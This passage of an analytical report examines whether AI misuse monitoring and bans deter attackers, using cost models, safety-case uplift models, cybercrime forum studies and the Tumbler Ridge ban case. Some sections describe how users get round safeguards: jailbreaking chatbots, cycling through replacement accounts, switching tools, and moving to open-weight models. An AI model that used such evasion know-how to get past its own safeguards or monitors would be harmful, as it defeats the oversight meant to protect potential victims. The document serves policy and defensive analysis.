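Redwood Research recognises that the approach fails if a user can consistently get past both the model's refusals and the monitors. Its main remedy is to use several different monitors, perhaps randomly selected for each request, so that one method is less likely to defeat them all. It also suggests that experts read some requests chosen at random. This fits the formula particularly well because the chance of a request being read doesn't depend on how harmless it looks to the software. If experts read a random 1% of requests and always recognise misuse, they have a 63% chance of catching someone who makes 100 requests, even if the software never flags anything. However, reading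 1% of all traffic is expensive, and experts may miss misuse that is apparent only when several requests are read together.

A developer can test for correlated failures by measuring whole attempts instead of single requests. The post proposes hiring several red teams (testers who play the attacker) and checking that none can make about 50 varied requests without a very high chance of being caught. If each request has an independent 5% chance of being caught, the monitor should catch a team that makes 50 requests 92% of the time. If the monitor catches 5% of requests but only half of the teams, the checks aren't independent, and the developer should use 50% rather than 92% as the chance of catching an attacker.

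The post sets a looser standard for cybercrime. It argues that AI mostly lowers the labour costs of existing hackers, so a single request does less harm, and that keeping the number of criminal requests the model answers to 100,000 or fewer might be enough to hold the damage below $100 million. But banned users can come back unless the company checks identity documents, and the post says a company probably couldn't demand those from everyone who uses its main product.

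### What a ban costs a propagandist

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled a user who returns after every ban. A propagandist needs a large number of short social media posts and chooses the cheapest way to produce them. Employees can write the posts by hand, or a language model can draft them and an employee can pick out the usable ones. The costs depend on these quantities:

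- w, the hourly wage, and L, the number of posts an employee writes in an hour, so a handwritten post costs w/L
- α, how many times faster an employee can review a draft than write a post, so reviewing one draft costs r = w/(αL)
- I, the inference cost, meaning the price of having the model produce one draft
- u, the share of drafts that are usable (Musser's own symbol is p)
- λ, the chance per draft that the developer detects the misuse and cuts off access
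- P, the cost of each detection to the propagandist, mainly the time it takes to regain access.

If a share u of the drafts is usable, the propagandist needs 1/u drafts for every post. Without monitoring, a post costs (r + I)/u. Monitoring adds an expected cost of λP to each draft, because each detection costs P and the detections occur at rate λ. A post then costs

(r + I + λP)/u

The propagandist goes back to writing by hand when this exceeds w/L. Rearranged, the condition for giving up the model is

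λ > (u × w/L − r − I)/P

Musser took wages and output quotas from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, chiefly the Internet Research Agency. Wages range from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average of $0.44 per handwritten post. Studies of programmers who use AI to complete code suggested that reviewing is 2 to 10 times faster than writing. Musser also assumed, "perhaps generously", that getting round a ban takes half an hour to two hours of an employee's time, worth $6.84 on average.

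If a handwritten post costs $0.44, each AI draft costs $0.088 to review and $0.01 to generate, and 75% of drafts are usable, then an AI-drafted post costs $0.098/0.75, or about $0.13. The propagandist stops using the model when λ, the detection rate per draft, exceeds (0.33 − 0.098)/6.84, or about 3.4%. At that point monitoring has eliminated the entire saving of $0.31 per post, or about $3.1 million over ten million posts. Raising the detection rate further adds no cost for the propagandist, who has already stopped using the model.

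Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from his ranges and found that the detection rate needed to drive the propagandist away averaged 4%, with 95% of the results between 0.9% and 12%. Detection rates below about 0.1% per draft had little effect on costs. Costs rose noticeably between 0.1% and 1%, and writing by hand became cheaper somewhere between 1% and 10%. In *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, a summary for policymakers published by his research institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Musser wrote that a 10% rate would be extremely hard to achieve in practice.

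An attacker who leaves the monitored model because of the expected cost of detection is deterred in the sense of d. The detection rate λ and the penalty P affect the condition only through their product, so doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the detection rate, and no detection rate deters anyone if P is zero. If identity checks raised the cost of each return a hundredfold, to $684, a detection rate of 0.034% would be enough to deter the attacker.

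The model assumes that every ban is equally easy to get round. At a detection rate of 3.4% per draft, producing ten million usable posts would involve about 450,000 detections, each adding the same hour or so of work. A developer that had banned the same office even a thousand times would probably have learned to recognise it, as Anthropic does when it links accounts through shared infrastructure. The constant penalty therefore probably understates the work that bans would add to a long campaign, though it may be realistic for a short one.

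### When an open-weight model is available

Writing by hand is an expensive fallback. Musser next gave the propagandist the option of downloading an open-weight model, which nobody can monitor. If the share of its drafts that are usable is v and its running costs are the same, each post costs (r + I)/v. The propagandist leaves the monitored model when

λP > (r + I) × (u − v)/v

The right-hand side is the cost of producing a draft multiplied by the monitored model's fractional advantage in quality. If the open-weight model is better, the advantage is negative and the propagandist uses the open-weight model whether or not anyone monitors the other, so that choice doesn't count towards d. The condition also assumes that AI drafting beats writing by hand, which on average requires about 25% of drafts to be usable.

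Now suppose the open-weight model is 90% as good as the monitored one, so that v is 67.5%. The monitored model's advantage is then one-ninth, and the threshold is 0.098/9/6.84, or about 0.16% per draft. The developer needs only about a twentieth of the previous detection rate to make the propagandist switch. But each post costs $0.145 on the open-weight model and $0.131 on the monitored one, so even perfect monitoring would cost the propagandist at most about $145,000 over ten million posts.

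| | Fallback: writing by hand | Fallback: open-weight model 90% as good |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate that drives the propagandist away | 3.4% per draft | 0.16% per draft |
| Cost per post after leaving | $0.44 | $0.145 |
| Most that monitoring can cost over ten million posts | $3.1 million | $145,000 |

The propagandist is easier to drive away from the monitored model because the next best option is almost as good. The wider the gap between the two, the higher the detection rate needed to make the propagandist leave, and the more leaving harms the campaign. A heavier penalty lowers the detection rate needed but doesn't widen the gap, so it doesn't increase the most harm that deterrence can do to the campaign.

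The effect on harm is clearer if the propagandist has a fixed budget. Without monitoring, ten million posts from the monitored model cost about $1.3 million. The same money buys nine million posts from the open-weight model or three million written by hand. Monitoring fully deters the propagandist from using the monitored model in both cases, so a count of deterred attempts would be the same, but the number of posts falls by 10% with the open-weight model and by 70% with handwritten posts. Musser's calculations fix the number of posts and let the budget rise, so they measure the cost to the propagandist, and the reader has to work out the change in harm.

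His results for the open-weight case are not entirely consistent, and the lower figures are the ones that follow from his model. He writes that an open-weight model 90% as good limits the imposed cost to under $250,000, which agrees with the calculation above. Elsewhere he gives $740,000 for models whose usable shares are 75% and 70%, although a closer rival should make the figure smaller. For that case, his formula gives about $93,000 at average values and at most about $930,000 for any values in his ranges, yet his 95% interval extends to $3 million.

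### Small campaigns and setup costs

Using an open-weight model also involves a setup cost, because someone has to install it and perhaps train it further for the task. Musser used $600 as an example, based on a 2023 project that brought an open model roughly to the level of GPT-3.5. This cost hardly matters for a campaign of ten million posts, but it does for one of 10,000. The smaller campaign would cost about $1,300 with the monitored model before monitoring adds any costs, about $2,050 with the open-weight model, and $4,400 if people wrote the posts by hand. The propagandist would switch to the open-weight model at a detection rate of about 0.8%, compared with 0.16% for the larger campaign, and monitoring could raise the campaign's costs by up to 57%, compared with 11%.

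Monitoring may affect small operators proportionally more than large ones. Musser found that if two models are equally good and the monitored one has a detection rate of 0.1% per draft, paying $600 for one's own model is worthwhile above roughly 130,000 drafts. He also thought propagandists may choose what is easy over what is cheapest. They might tolerate monitoring because switching is too much trouble. Or they might give up on AI after one ban, in which case monitoring would prevent more harm than the cost comparison implies.

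### Figures from 2023

Musser based the inference cost on the prices that OpenAI and Cohere charged in 2023, and the wages on reports from 2014 to 2022. Prices for text of a given quality have fallen a lot since then, but this makes little difference because reviewing drafts accounted for most of the cost. Even if inference were free, the threshold for going back to writing text manually would rise only from 3.4% to 3.5%.

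The review cost matters much more. In 2023 Musser thought that most campaigns would keep a human reviewer. If a present-day AI system did the reviewing at negligible cost, only the $0.01 for inference would remain. Monitoring could then impose up to $4.3 million in costs over ten million posts if the propagandist's fallback were writing by hand, since the propagandist would have more to lose. If the fallback were an open-weight model 90% as good, monitoring could impose only about $15,000, and a detection rate of 0.016% would be enough to make the propagandist switch to it. Automating review therefore makes the open-weight alternative more important.

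Closed and open-weight models have both improved since 2023, and the result depends on the gap between them at the attacker's task. In the policy summary, CSET judged that the best models were mostly closed and that a detection rate of roughly 1% per output might be enough to push propagandists to open ones. With the average values used here, 1% is the threshold when the open-weight model is about 59% as good as the closed one. Penalties may also have grown where developers demand proof of identity from users they suspect of misuse, as Anthropic now can. A developer could update P by paying testers to regain access after a ban and timing them.

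The model covers only the cost of producing text. Running a network of fake accounts may cost more than writing the posts, in which case even a large increase in writing costs would be a small part of the operation's budget. The model also leaves out the quality of the text. A propagandist may find a language model worth using even when it costs more than writing by hand, because it avoids the mistakes of non-native writers, and would then tolerate more detection than the formula predicts.

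### Users who stay and adapt

Musser's propagandist either keeps using the model as before or stops. An attacker can also keep using it in ways that attract less attention. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) studied this response in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, using a theoretical model of detectors for AI-written text, such as those that schools and conferences use. The detector penalises anyone whose text has too much of a certain feature. Each user decides how much of the writing to give to a language model and how much to edit the result to remove that feature.

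Under certain conditions, a sufficiently heavy penalty provably makes some users rely on the language model more than they would with no detector. The detected feature can itself make the text worse. Once the penalty gives these users a reason to edit it out, they can use the model more for what it does better than they do. Adding the detector never makes the feature more common, so someone who tracked only that feature could think the policy was working.

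Jagadeesan and colleagues' model is at most an analogy for misuse monitoring, because its users are writers who want good text and are penalized only if the finished text is flagged. Still, it describes a response that a simple choice between staying and leaving cannot represent.

### Safeguards as lost time

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute, with Redwood Research and other collaborators, published an example for safeguards against misuse. The example uses an "uplift model" to estimate the risk from a hypothetical developer's AI assistant that could help novices make a dangerous pathogen. According to the Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, this model estimates how far safeguards "actually dissuade real-world misuse".

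To measure how much time safeguards cost an attacker, a red team tries to get the assistant to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long it takes. The result is an evasion-time curve, E(r), the total extra time needed to get r requests answered despite the safeguards. The curve includes delays from bans. If a user is banned after every 20 requests on average and needs four days to regain access, bans add 0.2 days per request, or 60 days for 300 requests. Experts adjust the figure for illegal ways of regaining access that the red team cannot try.

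The next step turns delay into a lower chance of success. Suppose a novice who faced no safeguards would make 10 requests a day. After 30 days they would have 300 answers and some chance of success. With the safeguards in the example, those 300 answers take 30 + 60 = 90 days. The model therefore gives the novice the same chance of success after 90 days with safeguards as after 30 days without them. Formally, if Q is the number of requests per day,

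success chance with safeguards at time r/Q + E(r) = success chance without safeguards at time r/Q

How much this helps depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. Threat experts estimate a distribution f(t) for the time that people put into an attempt. They also estimate the number of attempts per year, a, and the damage from each success, D. If s(t) is the chance of success after time t, the yearly risk is

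R = a × D × ∫ s(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how many people spend each length of time. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

The published formula for the risk with no assistant appears to contain a misprint. It uses the success curve for people who have an assistant without safeguards, but the definitions call for the curve for people who have no assistant. As printed, the formula would compare the safeguarded assistant with an unsafeguarded one, so the uplift would be zero or negative for any safeguards that cause delay, however weak. It would also never use the no-assistant curve, which is defined separately. The example below uses the no-assistant curve.

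Suppose 10 novices a year make an attempt, and they differ in how long they persist. Safeguards triple the time needed, as in the case above.

| Time spent | Share of attempts | Success, no assistant | Success, assistant without safeguards | Success, assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 270 days | 10% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
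| Weighted average | | 0.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% |

Each entry in the last column is the value in the column to its left at a third of the time. The entry at 30 days is zero because it corresponds to 10 days without safeguards, and the safety case assumes that no novice succeeds in less than two weeks. With 10 attempts a year, the expected number of successes is 0.08 with no assistant, 0.72 with an unsafeguarded one and 0.16 with a safeguarded one. The safeguards therefore cut the uplift, which is the increase over having no assistant, from 0.64 to 0.08 successes a year.

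### People who never start

All 10 novices in the example begin an attempt. Some run out of patience, and the safeguards make them less likely to succeed before then, but the number of attempts is an input that the safeguards cannot change. The example therefore assumes zero deterrence (d = 0). The effect that the institute calls "dissuading" is mostly delay, which should be classed with blocking.

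The model also leaves out fear of prosecution. In it, the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires, so a ban that delays an attempt by four days has the same value whether or not the developer also gives the user's name to the police. Yet Redwood Research's earlier proposal relied on that threat, and a novice willing to spend nine months on a weapon might not accept a serious risk of prison.

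One way to add deterrence is to replace a with N, the number of would-be attempts, and split them. If a share d stays away, the expected number of successes is

N × [(1 − d) × S + d × B]

where S is the average chance of success on the monitored system and B is the average chance for those who stay away, which is zero if they give up entirely. With N = 10, d = 0.5 and S = 1.6%, the total is 0.08 if the deterred novices give up and 0.12 if they carry on without an assistant. Both are better than the original 0.16.

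But if the deterred novices turn to an open-weight model that is equally capable and has no safeguards, B is 7.2% and the total rises to 0.44. Deterrence can then do more harm than good, because it drives people away from a system that would have slowed them down. The example doesn't show how likely this is, but B has to be estimated along with d.

Holding the number of attempts fixed can also make the risk look too low. A capable assistant might encourage people who would not otherwise have tried. If it raised the number of attempts from 10 to 15, the safeguarded assistant would lead to 0.24 expected successes instead of 0.16, and the uplift would double from 0.08 to 0.16. The safety case requires cautious assumptions, so experts would have to choose a number of attempts that allowed for this. The safety case also includes a simulation of a way to defeat the safeguards suddenly becoming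 public. In the example run, risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit. The simulation assumes that the news leaves the rate of attempts unchanged, although people who had been holding back would have more reason to try.

Some risk models already let the number of attackers vary. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out nine models of cyberattacks and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. The estimates come partly from a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an overview of the same approach, explains that separating the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes shows whether AI brings in new attackers or leads existing ones to attack more often. The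 models are meant to measure how much AI adds to the threat, but a developer studying monitoring could use the same division to distinguish people who give up altogether from people who try less often.

### One detection rate, three results

Much of the difference between the models comes from what they assume happens after a detection. Suppose a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each harmful request. In Redwood Research's calculation, a bioterrorist who needs 100 requests is almost certain to face a permanent ban and an FBI investigation. For Musser's propagandist, the same monitor adds an expected $0.34 to the cost of each draft, enough to make writing by hand cheaper. In the uplift model, if a ban sets the attacker back an hour and a quarter, the average Musser assumed, the monitor adds an expected delay of less than four minutes per request. The total over 100 requests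 is about six hours, which would hardly affect someone prepared to work for months.

A developer can't choose among these results by improving its classifier. It has to find out whether banned users come back, how long that takes them, and whether it can identify them well enough for the police to act. The evidence behind the other inputs is uneven:

| Model | What counts as deterrence | Inputs with some evidence | Inputs that are guesses |
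|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Nothing directly; the result is the chance of catching a user | None in the calculation itself, though red teams could test the detection rate | Requests needed, 5% detection rate, independence |
| Musser | Leaving the monitored model because another method is cheaper | Wages, posts per hour, inference prices, review speed (from programmers) | Time to get round a ban, usable share, detection rate |
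| AI Security Institute | Nothing before an attempt starts; delay lowers the chance of success | Evasion time and the assistant's capabilities, once a developer has tested them | Number of attempts, willingness to spend time, damage, success curves |

The published safety case describes a hypothetical developer, so even its testable inputs are placeholders until a real developer replaces them with its own values. Red teams are the most practical source for several of these values, including the detection rate over a whole attempt and the time an attacker loses to a ban.

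In Musser's model, the propagandist knows the true detection rate and reacts to it exactly, and the other two models leave out attackers' beliefs. Red teams also can't supply p, the attackers' own estimate of the risk. Testers paid by a developer to attack its system have already agreed to try, so their behaviour can't show how many other people would have stayed away.

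## When misuse moves to another model or account

A person who stops using a monitored AI system may still try to commit the crime. The first section described displacement to an open-weight model, but a deterred or banned person can also move to a new account, another developer's model or a different method. If the move takes no time, money or effort, monitoring reduces the misuse in one developer's logs without making victims safer. Usually the move takes some of these, and the benefit of monitoring is the harm prevented by that added difficulty.

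### What each move costs

| Move | What the person may lose | When they lose nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New account with the same developer | Time and money; each return also gives the developer more evidence | Replacements are instant and nothing links them to the old account |
| Another developer's model | Quality, if that model is worse; the other developer may also catch them | The model is as good and its developer watches less closely |
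| Open-weight model | Quality, speed and the price of hardware | The model is good enough for the task and the person can already run it |

Switching to a new account with the same developer doesn't count towards the deterred share, d, because the attempts still take place on the monitored system. Moving to another developer or to an open-weight model can count if fear of being caught caused the move.

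The share of time that a banned user remains active depends on how long each account lasts and how long it takes to replace. If accounts last seven days on average and a replacement takes one day, the user is active for seven days in every eight, or 87.5% of the time. If the developer improves its detection so that accounts last only one day, this falls to 50%. But if a replacement takes ten minutes, the user is active more than 99% of the time in both cases, and faster detection makes almost no difference unless it stops harmful requests before the model answers them.

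### What cybercriminals tell each other

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the largest study of how low-level offenders use AI, and it draws on their own conversations. It uses a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched the collection for AI-related words and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

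Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them closely. They drew 600 at random, half spread across forums and dates and half across topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding. The random samples corrected for this selection, which overrepresented a fairly small part of the conversation. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

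The forums advertised "Dark AI" services, chatbots that supposedly had no safeguards and had learned from hacking material. These are an obvious alternative for someone ChatGPT refuses or bans. In most of the discussion, people asked for free access or speculated about what the services might do. People who had tried them complained that the code didn't work without a lot of expert guidance, and the researchers found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with them. The apparent developers of one much-publicised service admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could get the same results by jailbreaking ChatGPT (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards).

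Jailbreaking the mainstream models also became harder. From late 2024, forum members complained that working methods were difficult to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models on their own machines, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. But those who switched had to use models that were generally much less useful, ran slowly and needed powerful hardware.

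Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails, their term for safeguards in general, add enough friction and cost to hold back large-scale criminal use, even though individuals can get around them. They also write that such measures "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers".

The researchers observed only the combined effect of refusals, filters, repairs to known jailbreaks, and bans, so they cannot tell how much of this friction comes from monitoring. Most of the complaints are about jailbreaks that stopped working, which is blocking rather than deterrence. Monitoring may have helped developers find those jailbreaks, but that would be a benefit of the information it provides, not of deterrence. The researchers mention that forum users see chatbots as a place where the police could watch them, so some users do think about detection, but the study doesn't estimate how many stayed away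 because of it.

Beginners may also have had little use for AI. Cybercriminals already share and sell ready-made scripts, and Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled users got little from AI coding tools by comparison. A beginner who sticks with an old script because it works would do so even if nobody monitored ChatGPT.

The forums are open to anyone, so the study misses invitation-only groups, private channels and state-backed hackers. Members may also keep a profitable method to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that a successful method would normally produce a market in tools and guides, and they saw none for the technical side of cybercrime. This is a good argument about mass-market crime, but it hardly applies to an intelligence service, which has no reason to sell its methods on a forum.

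### An industry that replaces accounts

In May 2026 Google reported that attackers were obtaining anonymous access to premium models through professional intermediaries and automated account registration. They cycled through accounts and exploited free trials to keep their costs down. Google describes the aim as getting round usage limits, but a group with a steady supply of accounts can also keep using the models after a ban.

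The forum study found the same trade at the retail level, with members reselling chatbot accounts and asking for help evading bans, as earlier members had done with social media accounts. Buying an account is risky, though. In the first half of 2026, the researchers saw a notable increase in sellers who took money for access to Claude and didn't provide it. These scams raise the cost of a ban for ordinary offenders without costing the developer anything.

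Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring some of these costs by tracking forum sellers' prices over time as a sign of how well safeguards work. Some sellers, for example, charged about a dollar for a fake nude image of a real person. A developer could also track the price of resold accounts. If the price of a working account doubled after the developer tightened its checks, replacing an account had probably become harder. The developer would need to rule out a rise in demand, which would also push the price up.

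Price matters to professional attackers too. Google's next report, in September, named the cost of premium models and computing power as one of the main barriers to attackers' use of AI, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Attackers can get around this barrier by theft. Google found a server with more than 23,800 stolen credentials, including access keys for AI services. In another case, a Chinese-linked espionage group used a switching tool to send its queries to Claude, Gemini or Codex, which come from three different developers, so a ban by one developer would still have left the group with the other two products.

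Google's cases and the forum study are compatible because they cover different people. Google learns about attackers from break-ins it investigates and from abuse of its own products, so it sees capable groups, while Hughes and colleagues see mostly small-time offenders. Hughes and colleagues also warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major threats, and Google sells security services. Even so, Google says it hasn't yet observed attackers using fully autonomous AI operations against real targets. Together, the two sources suggest that bans seriously inconvenience beginners and are a running expense for organised groups.

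### The Tumbler Ridge ban

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Most of the victims were at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months before the attack without telling the police, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported.

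OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the user in June 2025. Staff reviewed the account and closed it, but they did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before it would contact the police. The user then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but the company discovered the second account only after her name became public.

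The ban ended her use of one account and showed her that OpenAI had objected to something she did. It did not put her in contact with anyone who could assess her or intervene. OpenAI also knew less about her afterwards, because she carried on under an account it had not connected to her. In terms of the decision condition, the ban may have raised her estimate of p, the chance of being caught, but it also showed her that C, the loss from being caught, was small.

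One case can't show that bans are useless. A banned user who abandons a plan doesn't make the news, so the cases that become public are nearly all failures. A referral might not have prevented the attack either. A column in Diario Las Américas, *Lo dicho a la inteligencia artificial puede llegar a la policía*, points out that police already knew the attacker and had visited her home because of mental health problems. They had once removed guns from the house and later returned them to their legal owner, but they had never seized the main weapon used at the school.

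How OpenAI reached its decision is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports survivors' allegations that the company's investigators recommended alerting the police and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that the head of that team took part in the decision or that public relations influenced it. The company had earlier explained its general caution by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

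OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria and will now consider a referral even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. The change increases the expected loss from being caught, which a ban alone barely does. It can deter only users who hear about it, and some of them may move to a service they think reports less.

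### How long the open-weight penalty lasts

People who move to an open-weight model give up less capability as those models improve. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks, and warned against generalising from that range.

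Deterrence stops providing a benefit once the people deterred can switch to an equally capable open-weight model. Suppose a new closed model makes possible a type of fraud that would cost victims $1 million a month, and monitoring deters everyone who would have used the model for it. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months and costs no more to use, the deterred fraudsters start then, and monitoring has saved $4 million. If it appears after seven months, monitoring has saved $7 million. A developer that claimed a full year's benefit of $12 million would overstate the savings by 200% in the first case and 71% in the second.

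Delaying a single attack helps only if something changes in the meantime. Otherwise, the attack happens later. In four months, a software company may find and repair the flaw the attacker wanted to exploit, or the attacker may lose interest or get arrested for something else.

This time limit applies to each capability separately. Better closed models give monitoring new capabilities to protect, so a programme can stay valuable for years even if the benefit from monitoring any one model lasts only months. The limit has already passed for tasks that open-weight models do well enough, which probably include drafting propaganda. In Musser's model, monitoring adds little to the costs of a propagandist who has a nearly equal open-weight alternative.

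The measured gap between the best models can understate how far behind some attackers would be. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so a forum member with a home computer can only run a smaller one, which may be much further behind. Well-resourced groups are less limited by hardware. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a Chinese-linked group that attacked US medical facilities and ran a local model on cloud systems it had broken into. Another intruder used hijacked cloud accounts to rent high-performance processors at the victim's expense.

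Someone who steals computing power runs a different risk of being caught, because the victim may notice the bill or the intrusion. This is the only risk of being caught that can increase when someone moves from a monitored model to an open-weight one. The report gives no reason for the medical group's choice of a local model, so it is not evidence that the group chose one because it feared monitoring.

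### When nearby crime falls as well

A police crackdown on one street can move crime to the next, an effect called displacement. In 2009 the criminologists Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the places or situations in which it happened. The evaluations provided 574 opportunities to look for displacement, and it appeared in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell beyond the project's target, an effect called diffusion of benefits. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall comparison, when crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the project had achieved.

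These percentages are shares of the observations in studies, so they don't mean that 26% of the prevented crimes moved. Researchers also look for displaced crime mainly in nearby places, so they can miss offenders who travel further or switch to another type of crime.

Weisburd and colleagues (2006) designed a study specifically to look for displacement. Police in Jersey City, New Jersey, concentrated on one area known for drug dealing and another known for prostitution, while researchers observed the surrounding streets. They found little sign that crime had moved there and strong evidence that those streets improved too. Interviews and fieldwork suggested that offenders were reluctant to move because it took effort and carried risks, and because they preferred places they knew.

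Something similar could happen among AI developers if offenders don't know exactly who monitors what. Someone who reads that OpenAI now refers more users to the police might assume that Google and Anthropic do the same, and avoid all three. Google and Anthropic would then benefit from publicity about OpenAI. This seems most likely for casual users, who have little reason to compare companies' policies.

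But the main reason crime stayed put in Jersey City applies only weakly to AI misuse. A drug dealer who moves has to find customers in an unfamiliar area, whereas a user can open another chatbot within minutes, and the switching tool described in Google's report makes the change almost effortless. Experienced users also compare safeguards. Forum members told each other that DeepSeek's models were less restricted than American ones, and Zhipu's staff moved to a rival's model because they considered its safeguards weaker.

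Diffusion is even less likely to reach open-weight models. Offenders near a police crackdown may wrongly believe that officers are watching their street too, but people who run a model on their own computer know that its developer can't see what they do. Publicity about monitoring might still make them worry about the police in general, but it could just as easily draw attention to the advantage of running a model privately.

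The most likely pattern is therefore some diffusion among casual users of the large commercial services, and displacement among organised groups. No study has measured either effect across AI developers. Several companies would have to compare their records, and even then they could not tell whether people had given up or moved to open-weight models. If attempts fell by 100 at one developer and rose by 60 in total at the others, either explanation could account for the remaining 40.

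### Telling other developers about a ban

Developers can make it harder for misuse to move elsewhere by warning each other. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) argues for a central reporting system because banned users can move to another model, or spread their work over several models to avoid detection. Some sharing already happens. Anthropic, for example, has passed cases on to industry partners.

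Sharing bans changes the decision to attempt misuse in two ways, which partly offset each other. The person from the first section has an expected gain of 10, a loss of 40 if caught, and a best alternative worth 4, which we can suppose is another developer's model. At a 20% risk of being caught, they expect only 2 from the monitored system, so they choose the rival. If the two developers share bans, getting caught at the rival brings a larger loss, and the alternative might be worth only 1. The person would then return to the first system, where they still expect 2.

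However, a ban from every major service is also a greater loss. If C rises from 40 to 60, the person expects 10 − 12 = −2 from the first system and stays away from it. If a developer sees more attempts after joining a sharing scheme, the scheme has not necessarily failed, because some of those people might otherwise have been using a competitor's model.

US law offers a precedent for central reporting. Online services must report any child sexual abuse material they detect to a national centre, but they don't have to search for it. Courts have upheld this arrangement partly because companies remain free not to search. De Mello Barreto thinks a similar rule could help AI developers coordinate, but warns that it might discourage monitoring, since companies could avoid having to report misuse by not looking for it. Developers could also move to encrypted systems or to models that run on users'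 own devices, where they couldn't see the conversations.

The main objection to sharing is privacy. People tell chatbots things they would tell few other people, and a report can reveal them to companies the user has no relationship with. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If a developer bans 1,000 people a year and 2% of the bans are wrong, 20 legitimate users lose one service. If every other developer copies the list, they lose all the major services, and they may not know which company to appeal to.

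Mistakes are likely because people can use the same words for different purposes. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* cites Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who says current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist inventing a murder from a person planning one. He thinks only patterns across several sessions can identify a credible threat. The article also quotes a law professor's warning that biased tools could flag minority groups more often, and notes that people might stop using chatbots for mental health support.

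OpenAI now faces pressure both to report users and to protect their privacy. Families and survivors are suing it for failing to report a user. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how it used personal information in the same case and has ordered it to produce documents. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported on 30 October that the company had asked a court to review the order.

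De Mello Barreto suggests several safeguards for mandatory monitoring that would also suit a sharing scheme. The rules could limit flagging to predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons, and prohibit the bulk transfer of unflagged conversations. They could also require the data to be deleted after a fixed period, restrict what the police may use it for, and let people sue if someone improperly accesses or shares their information. TechCentral.ie describes a proposal for independent bodies that would assess threats and manage the exchange of data while keeping users anonymous.

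The strength of the privacy objection depends on what developers share. To disrupt the trade in replacement accounts, they can exchange technical details, such as the servers a reseller uses or the pattern of its registrations. These details reveal relatively little about anyone's conversations, though innocent customers may share a server with an offender. Sharing them also targets the organised groups that a single ban affects least.

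In a case like Tumbler Ridge, companies would have to share more sensitive information. Another company would have needed identifying details to recognise the user, and some account of what she had written to judge the danger. Roblox, a gaming platform, also banned an account of hers over a game that simulated a shooting spree, although it is unclear whether it did so before the attack. Combining the two bans might have made the threat look more credible. But companies would have had to share a teenager's name on suspicion of a crime she had not yet committed, and the same rules would apply to every teenager who writes violent fiction.

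## Estimating attempts that developers do not see

Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 50 attempts at misuse in a month. That number depends on three quantities:

detections = N × (1 − d) × q

The developer knows only the left-hand side, not the would-be attempts (N), the deterred share (d) or the detection probability (q), so 50 detections fit very different situations:

| Situation | N | d | q | Attempts deterred | Attempts missed |
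|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest in misuse | 100 | 0% | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Strong deterrence | 1,000 | 90% | 50% | 900 | 50 |
| Poor detection | 5,000 | 0% | 1% | 0 | 4,950 |

Waiting for more data doesn't help. Even if all three quantities stayed constant, each new month would only supply the same equation again.

Competition authorities have this problem with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. They observe the cartels they convict but not the ones they deter, as Harrington (2022) points out in *Developing More Vigorous Anti Cartel Enforcement by Promoting Deterrence*. Many authorities offer leniency, a lighter penalty for a cartel member that confesses. Leniency applications fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The future of leniency programmes* (2023). There may have been fewer cartels, or just as many cartels but fewer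 confessions.

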